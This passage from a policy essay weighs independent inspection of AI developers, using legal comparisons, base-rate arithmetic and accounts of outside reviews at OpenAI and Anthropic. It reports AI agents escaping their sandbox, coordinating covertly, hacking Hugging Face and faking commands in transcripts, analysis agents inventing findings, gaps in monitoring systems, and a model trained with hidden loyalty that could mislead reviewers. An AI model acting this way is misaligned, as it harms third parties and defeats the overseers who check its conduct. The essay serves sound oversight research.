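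The FCA then investigated the unit's senior managers and took no action against them. Its *Statement on the Financial Conduct Authority's further investigative steps* (2018) reports that the FCA found no evidence that they were dishonest. The FCA also had no power to fine the bank or its managers for this conduct, because lending to businesses was largely unregulated. Similarly, a reviewer might prove the engineer's accusation that the chief executive used the model for private political ends, and the attorney general might then find that no law forbade it.

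The RBS review is good evidence that an independent reviewer can separate the true parts of an accusation from the false ones, but it does little to show that this can happen quickly or quietly, because Tomlinson's allegations were public from the start. The FCA says its ordinary investigative powers are usually more suitable than a skilled person review when it only wants evidence about past events to decide whether to punish a firm. The engineer's allegations are mostly about past events, but whether the model still favours the chief executive is a technical question that a skilled person could assess.

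### How much evidence each procedure requires

| Procedure | Evidence required | Warning to the company | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York interim monitor | The attorney general is likely to win, and fairness favours an order | Yes, in open court | The court, the attorney general and the company |
| English search order | An extremely strong case, very serious damage, and a real possibility that the defendant will destroy evidence | None | The accuser's side |
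| Düsseldorf procedure | A "sufficient probability" of infringement, and no other reasonable way to get the evidence | Usually none | The court and the lawyers, then perhaps the accuser |
| UK skilled person review | The regulator reasonably needs a report | Usually | The regulator, and usually the firm |

Courts require so much evidence for a search order because the defendant has little protection when the judge decides. The judge hears only the accuser, who is often a competitor with an interest in seeing the defendant's secrets. The defendant may be unable to object until the accuser's lawyers arrive to search. A court can later cancel the order and award compensation, but it can't make people forget what they have read. Requiring strong written evidence partly makes up for not hearing the defendant's side.

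A firm facing a skilled person review has much less to fear. It accepted supervision when it chose to enter a regulated industry. The regulator isn't a competitor, usually consults the firm beforehand, and must keep what it learns confidential. A review can still be expensive and unpleasant, but a firm that has done nothing wrong will probably avoid public damage.

Surprise alone does not explain why some courts demand more evidence than others. The Düsseldorf and English courts both order inspections without warning, but the Düsseldorf courts accept less evidence because a neutral expert carries out the inspection, the accuser stays outside, and the court controls who reads the report. Engoron required James to show that she would probably win, even though he gave the Trump Organization a full hearing. His order let an outsider look at the company's records and also restricted the company's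 use of its own property.

These comparisons support the first premise, with a condition. Courts and regulators accept weaker evidence for an inspection than for a finding, but they accept the weakest evidence where the inspection does the least damage. A legislature that wanted to let a reviewer inspect an AI developer on thin evidence would therefore have to include protections like Germany's. Even then, the engineer might need more than a statement. A copied log entry or the name of a training file could supply the "concrete indications" that a German court looks for.

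### What an inspection does to the odds

An attorney general who inspects on weak evidence needs to know how far to trust the result. Suppose, with entirely invented numbers, that accusations like the engineer's are true 5% of the time. A reviewer detects 70% of the true ones, and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Out of 2,000 such accusations, 100 would be true and 1,900 false. If reviewers inspected every company, the results would look like this:

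| | Reviewer confirms the accusation | Reviewer finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accusations | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| False accusations | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 165 | 1,835 | 2,000 |

Reviewers would confirm 165 accusations, of which 70 would be true. The probability that an accusation is true therefore rises from 5% to about 42% (70 ÷ 165) after a confirmation and falls from 5% to about 1.6% (30 ÷ 1,835) after a clean report.

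The 42% figure is low, even though the reviewer is usually right, because false accusations outnumber true ones by 19 to 1. Even a small error rate on the false accusations produces more mistaken confirmations than correct ones. A single confirmation would therefore not meet the civil threshold for a finding, and an attorney general who announced such confirmations would be wrong more often than right.

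A confirmation would still justify a closer look. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checked the 165 confirmed cases, that reviewer would confirm 49 of the 70 true ones and about 5 of the 95 false ones. An accusation that both reviewers confirmed would be about 91% likely to be true. This assumes the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on the same doctored logs, the second confirmation would add very little.

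A clean report would be a good reason not to sue, but it wouldn't prove the company innocent, because reviewers would miss 30 of the 100 true cases. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection rate, which depends on the reviewer's access and methods. If the reviewer caught only 20% of true cases, the attorney general would learn almost nothing from a clean report, because it would lower the probability of wrongdoing only from 5% to 4.2%.

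On the same numbers, reviewers would carry out about 29 inspections for each true case they caught, and would wrongly confirm one or two accusations. At €250,000 per inspection, the top of the German range, catching one true case would cost about €7 million. If each inspection instead cost $71 million, roughly what Glencore paid per year for its two monitors, catching one would cost about $2 billion. Inspecting on a 5% suspicion could easily be worthwhile at the lower cost if the harm were serious, but would be hard to defend at the higher one. A low threshold therefore makes sense only for short, narrow inspections.

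Better initial evidence also makes the reviewer's finding more reliable. If the engineer's documents raised the starting probability to 20%, the reviewer's confirmation would raise it to about 78%. Requiring some corroboration protects innocent companies from inspection and lets the attorney general rely more on a reviewer who reports a problem.

### Objections to inspecting before a finding

Companies often call an inspection of this kind a fishing expedition, a search through someone's records in the hope of finding something to accuse them of. To guard against this, German courts require the patent holder to specify what it wants to inspect as precisely as possible, and don't let it use the procedure to look for infringements it has no reason to suspect.

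The Unified Patent Court goes further. In a 2025 dispute between OTEC and STEROS, two makers of metal-finishing technology, its inspection order allowed the findings to be used as evidence only in the lawsuit the inspection was meant to support, according to Mondaq. The patent holder would lose the benefit of the inspection unless it filed that lawsuit within 31 calendar days or 20 working days.

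An order in the engineer's case could be similarly narrow. It could name the chief executive, the model and the period in question, and limit the reviewer to finding out whether the alleged use and training took place. But a narrow order can miss serious problems. If Promontory had looked only at whether RBS pushed healthy businesses into its restructuring unit, it would have cleared the bank and missed the widespread mistreatment. A sensible compromise would let the reviewer report an unexpected finding only if it posed a serious danger, and require the attorney general to get a new order before investigating it further.

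Malicious accusers are harder to deal with. A resentful employee could invent an allegation, or a competitor could encourage a false one, just to put the developer through an inspection. Search orders and the Düsseldorf procedure discourage this by making the accuser liable for the company's losses, but few engineers could afford to compensate a leading AI developer, and the risk of liability would silence honest accusers too. The state could pay compensation instead, and prosecute people who knowingly lied in a sworn statement. Keeping the report from the accuser, as German courts can, would also prevent accusers from using the procedure to steal secrets.

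Nobody could screen out every false accusation, and a large number of them would make inspections less informative. If only 1% of accusations were true, an accusation confirmed by the reviewer in the invented example would still have just a 12% chance of being true. An attorney general would have to notice when false accusations became more common and ask for stronger evidence before sending in a reviewer.

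Inspections also disrupt innocent companies. An AI developer might have to take engineers away from urgent work to explain its systems, or delay a release. In the RBS review, the evidence on a typical customer filled around ten binders, and some cases filled more than 60. That review was so large partly because it covered six years of a bank's dealings with thousands of small businesses. Checking what one executive did with one model should take far less work, particularly if the reviewer copies the relevant records on the first day and analyses them elsewhere. A fixed deadline would help, since a review that took 32 months, as Promontory's did, would come too late to address concerns about a model already in service.

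US companies could also object that inspections violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects business premises from unreasonable searches. A court would probably reject a law that let officials enter an AI developer's premises whenever they liked. But the Supreme Court has allowed inspections without the probable cause that a criminal search requires. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing either specific evidence of a violation or that they chose the business under a neutral general plan.

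In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A developer notified of an inspection would need a similar chance to object. As with a special master, the judge might first have to order the developer to preserve its logs and models.

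US civil courts can order surprise inspections only under strict conditions. Since 2016, a federal law has let judges order the seizure of property without warning in "extraordinary circumstances" to stop the spread of stolen trade secrets. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and an independent technical expert who has promised secrecy can help them. Congress wrote the law for owners of trade secrets, so an attorney general who wanted a surprise inspection of an AI developer would need a new statute or a warrant.

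## Outside reviewers inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Several outsiders have already reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. The companies invited them and accepted the terms, so their work is weak evidence that anyone could force a reviewer on an unwilling developer. It is much better evidence of what a reviewer gets to see, how quickly, and how much the reviewer can publish.

### The review of Sam Altman's dismissal

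On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened.

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents over three months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their conclusions. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board.

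Part of the case against Altman came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, who testified in 2025 that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. WilmerHale's review therefore resembles the engineer's case, in that outsiders examined a chief executive whom an insider had accused.

But the board that hired the lawyers also decided what to tell the public, and its summary contained no evidence that a reader could check. The lawyers were investigating candour and trust, which they could do through interviews and emails. Investigating the engineer's allegations would also require examining training runs and usage logs.

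### METR's reviews of company risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are. The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what Anthropic was keeping from the public.

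In March 2026 METR (2026) again reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report, this one on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

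For that work the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Reviewers with this material can expose a weak argument, but they depend on the company's account of the facts. If Anthropic had left a secret training run out of its report, METR probably would not have noticed.

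METR has also tested models directly, in a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

Anthropic kept formal control over some of the paper reviews. It could veto publication of the one METR released on 20 October 2026, or redact any part of it, but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated METR's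 wider access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test got around the barriers meant to isolate them, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the attack and the terms on which they worked.

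OpenAI set the formal period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the heading of Redwood's copy of the findings confirms those dates. Some accounts give 7 to 13 July instead, because the researchers concentrated on those days and almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI told the researchers it had started the period on 26 June because that was the day a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board. They were not allowed to check this. The limits also excluded some important events. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

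The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

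METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The agreement's first six questions closely follow that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three of METR's topics are not in the agreement: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

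The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. None of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's managers had known or decided.

### What the researchers could see

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, following METR's usual policy, but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

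On the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They told the company that this set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. In total, the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

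The extra visits let the researchers correct mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, which usually referred to one of the agents organising the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might have published the error.

The outside reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and then test whether it was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board.

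This check is clever because anyone who held back an awkward transcript would also have had to remove that agent's messages from the board. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and a company determined to deceive a reviewer could have edited both. The agents themselves had tampered with some of the evidence by faking commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes the researchers found were small tests.

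The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The transcripts were enough to reconstruct what the agents had done. A reviewer in the engineer's case would have more need to run the model, because transcripts of past use might not reveal a loyalty that appears only in particular conversations.

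Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes, so the three researchers could not have read them all. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI had to switch off safety filters that interfered with this work, and by the third visit it had raised the researchers' usage limit tenfold.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since it accounted for the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. One of its analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was malicious.

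Wijk and colleagues found no specific instance of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. This would be a serious weakness in the engineer's case, because if the chief executive had trained the company's models to favour the chief executive's interests, they could mislead a reviewer who used them to search the records. The reviewer would need another company's model, or one that predated the alleged training.

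### Redactions and good relations

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It let them quote only 30 extracts from the agents' chains of thought, though their private report to the company had contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

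The researchers could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that, apart from the omissions they pointed out, it had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that an unwelcome report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. A reviewer with a court's authority would have less reason to be tactful, because the next company could not refuse to be reviewed.

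On the other hand, cooperation made the work fast. The researchers arrived 18 days after the attack on Hugging Face began and published four weeks later, whereas Google's technical committee took 143 days to make its first demand for documents. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If so, the company showed the three researchers it invited far more than it showed the state.

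Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar plan to have METR independently review two incidents involving the company's models, alongside Anthropic's own review. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. Altman soon made a similar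 pledge for OpenAI.

Agreeing on terms proved harder. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

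The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since the same few organisations review several competing developers. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk.

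Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, two days after the Reuters story. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported in Japanese that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

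Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

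METR's first major assessment after the announcement, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

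Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check most of the reasoning. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

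Despite the redactions, not all of METR's conclusions were favorable to Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

An attorney general could accept heavy redactions to a public report if the terms guaranteed the attorney general an unredacted copy. The redactions were a bigger problem for METR's arrangement, which was meant to inform the public.

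### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended). Each works on site within a scope agreed with the company. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

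Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger projects. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

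Transluce has a narrower task. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the job properly.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, and Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors all its uses.

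Apollo accepted the more limited pilot after OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. It is probably the least burdensome protection for a reviewer with restricted access, since a company that withholds important records must expect the public to hear about it.

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and OpenAI's pilots disappointed people who had taken that pledge literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilots did not meet the pledge.

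OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on AI, and Mowshowitz accepted that this was plausible. But the company did not mention Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz saw the omission as a sign that OpenAI might be retreating from it. The pilots could still lead to fuller access later.

### The terms compared

| Review | Access | Who publishes | Redaction | Delay |
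|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale at OpenAI (2023–24) | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | OpenAI, in a summary | OpenAI chose what to release | Three months from hiring to summary |
| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report (20 October 2026) | The internal version of the report | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Any part, though Anthropic removed nothing | Anthropic could block publication altogether |
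| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine employees, but not the main model | The researchers | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Four weeks from agreement to publication |
| METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | METR, with no veto | Any non-public information in the November assessment, but METR could disclose this | Three weeks from announcement to first assessment |
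| OpenAI's embedded assessors (from November 2026) | On site, within an agreed scope | The assessors | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one |

The companies have given up control over reviewers' conclusions more readily than control over the evidence. By November 2026, METR could publish an unwelcome judgement about Anthropic, but Anthropic could still remove most of the supporting facts.

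### Doubts about METR's independence

A month before the plan to embed METR at Anthropic took effect, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges flatly answered no, for four reasons.

The first is personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

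Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This is a good objection to treating METR as a general regulator, but it is weaker against a review of one accusation. Three researchers reconstructed most of the Hugging Face attack in six days, though with a great deal of help from AI.

The third concern is METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The money came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

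*Updates*, published by METR, reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of that, so fear of losing them probably had little influence on its findings. The size of METR's budget doesn't resolve the complaint about where the donations come from.

Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic could ask METR's staff to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. For an interim review, this is the most important objection, because the reviewer would be most useful when the company most wanted to remove it. Gyges calls it the least important.

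METR's published work is the best evidence against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May it found fault with Anthropic's risk report, and in November it disclosed the heavy redactions and questioned whether the company's models had passed a warning threshold. Formal distance does not guarantee rigour. Lehman's auditors at Ernst & Young worked for a separate firm with professional rules on independence, yet they accepted a Lehman executive's word about Repo 105. But METR was judging Anthropic's models and arguments in these cases, and it has not yet publicly accused a company's leaders of misconduct.

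The companies accept part of the criticism. Anthropic stated that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

### Accusations and executives' conduct

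No technical review at either company is reported to have begun with an employee's accusation. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic wanted an outside opinion on them. The Hugging Face investigation followed an attack on another company, and the embedded evaluations followed promises by Amodei and Altman. The published scopes of these reviews cover models, tests, safeguards and company procedures, but not executives' personal conduct.

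WilmerHale examined a chief executive's conduct, but as lawyers working for the board. Nobody has yet combined that kind of inquiry with the technical access METR has since had, and investigating the engineer's accusation would require both.

The embedded evaluators might still come across the problem. Apollo's staff will be at OpenAI while it trains and uses its models, but they are looking for models that resist their developer's control. A model trained to favour the chief executive would be doing what the head of the company wanted. METR's role at Anthropic fits the problem better, because Amodei's proposal covered training processes and compliance with safety commitments. An employee there who suspected a secret training run could approach the METR team, who would probably know which records to ask for.

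The METR team would then be investigating the head of the company that had let it in. Anthropic could withhold the records, redact the findings or withdraw the team's access, and METR could do little beyond telling the public that it had met resistance. That publicity might persuade a company that cares about its reputation to cooperate, but an attorney general who needed to know whether the engineer was right could not rely on it.

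## What a technical reviewer could establish

The second premise of the argument for interim review is that a technical reviewer could tell a true accusation from a false one. This is realistic for some parts of the engineer's story and doubtful for others. The two allegations call for different kinds of evidence. The alleged private use of an unreleased model is in the past, so a reviewer would have to reconstruct it from records. The version allegedly trained to favour the chief executive may still exist, and if so a reviewer could test it.

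### Records of private use

| Record | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened the model, when, and from which device | Someone else may have used the account |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user wanted, and so whether the purpose was political | The company may not store them, or may delete them on a schedule |
| Computing job records | When a group of chips ran a model, which version, and at whose request | Staff can mislabel a job, and a few conversations are too small to stand out |
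| Storage records | Who copied the model's files or saved a new version | Engineers copy models for ordinary reasons |
| Staff messages | Who asked for an exception to the logging rules, and why | People may have arranged it by phone or in person |

Each of these records is weak evidence on its own. A prompt about an election, for example, might be a legitimate test of the model. The reviewer would look for corroborating records from separate systems, such as a session from the chief executive's laptop, a computing job at the same hour, and a campaign document on the laptop that matches the model's output.

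The traces left would depend on how the chief executive avoided the logs. Using someone else's account leaves a normal log entry under that person's name. Running a separate copy of the model takes chips and a copy of its files, so it should show up in the job and storage records. Deleting log entries afterwards may leave a gap, or a mismatch with a backup.

Comparing the logs with the total computing power used would catch only large unlogged projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips running the model processed 10 billion tokens in a month, and that crashes and tests left 1% of them, or 100 million tokens, out of the logs. If the chief executive drafted speeches in 200 private conversations of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be 2 million tokens, which is only 2% of that gap and would not stand out. A secret operation with thousands of agents might be large enough to notice.

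Outsiders may hold better evidence than the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. If the chief executive sent the model's work to a campaign or a consultant, the recipient may still have it. An attorney general could look for those copies without entering the developer's offices.

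Developers' own monitoring has had gaps. In 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. The system is meant to detect misbehaving models, but a chief executive who knew of such a vulnerability could also exploit it.

### Preserving the evidence first

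Someone who controls the records could delete many of them within minutes. Companies also delete logs automatically after a set period, so evidence can disappear without anyone meaning to hide it.

Even US government agencies may discard some records of their AI use. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record, and that agencies can destroy "transitory" records once they no longer need them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. The records law they discuss covers only federal agencies, so a private developer has even more freedom to discard records.

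The company has to preserve the evidence before the first interview, because the interview might alert the chief executive. A court order could require the company to suspend automatic deletion, keep every saved version of the model, and copy the relevant logs to storage that the chief executive's staff can't alter. The reviewer could then compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The court could hold these hashes instead of the secret files.

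A reviewer who hashes a file can later check whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was accurate to begin with. If someone had doctored the logs a week before the reviewer hashed them, the reviewer would be preserving the doctored version.

The engineer says the chief executive avoided the normal logs, so those logs could look the same whether the accusation was true or false. The attorney general would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report based on them, as in the earlier example of a reviewer with a low detection rate.

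Finding nothing unusual in the records would be more informative if the reviewer also tested whether the records capture unlogged use. Staff could run the model in every way that might avoid the normal logs, while the reviewer checked what traces each attempt left. If every attempt appeared in the storage or job records, and those records showed nothing unusual for the disputed period, the accusation would look much weaker. But the reviewer would have to think of the right method, and the company's systems might have changed since that period.

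### The Justice Department's test for records

A company that keeps few records of its AI use may now have to justify that choice to federal prosecutors. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence".

According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of what the AI system did. The suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A reviewer checking the engineer's story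 would need to ask much the same questions.

Blanche used zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under it, the model's provider doesn't store prompts and outputs, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company may have a good reason to keep less, such as privacy law, but Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat that defence.

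The memorandum doesn't require anyone to keep logs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it "creates no new legal obligations" and prescribes no recordkeeping procedure. It also doesn't give state attorneys general the power to send in a reviewer. Its main value for interim review is probably indirect, because a developer that expects prosecutors to ask about its records has a reason to keep better ones before anyone accuses it. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance, a co-chair of its AI task force encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing".

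### Testing whether the model favours the chief executive

A reviewer would first need to obtain the right model. After the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Representative Casar asked OpenAI to identify every model involved by name and version, because it was unclear whether public reports described two models or two versions of one. The engineer's developer might have dozens of versions, only one of which was trained to favour the chief executive.

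Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. The reviewer could put the same questions to copies from before and after the suspected training to see when a bias appeared. The questions should also cover other executives, since So and Imas found that some models lean towards a boss without being trained to. Suppose the reviewer asks each version to judge 400 business disputes in which the developer's chief executive takes one side, and 400 matching disputes in which another company's chief executive does. The invented results below show how often the model sides with the executive.

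| Version | Developer's chief executive | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the suspected training | 52% | 51% |
| After the suspected training | 68% | 53% |

Support for the developer's chief executive rose by 16 percentage points, and support for other executives rose by 2. The 14-point difference is the bias specific to this chief executive that appeared during training. With 400 independent disputes in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so chance would rarely produce a result this large. If support had risen equally for all the executives, the engineer would probably have noticed a general tendency to side with executives.

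Even a clear result wouldn't show that anyone meant to cause the bias, which might have come from a large number of flattering company documents about the chief executive in the training data. Intent also matters legally, since Blanche told prosecutors in the memorandum that unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't create criminal liability on its own. To establish intent, the reviewer would have to find out who added the relevant training data, who started the training run, and what instructions they had.

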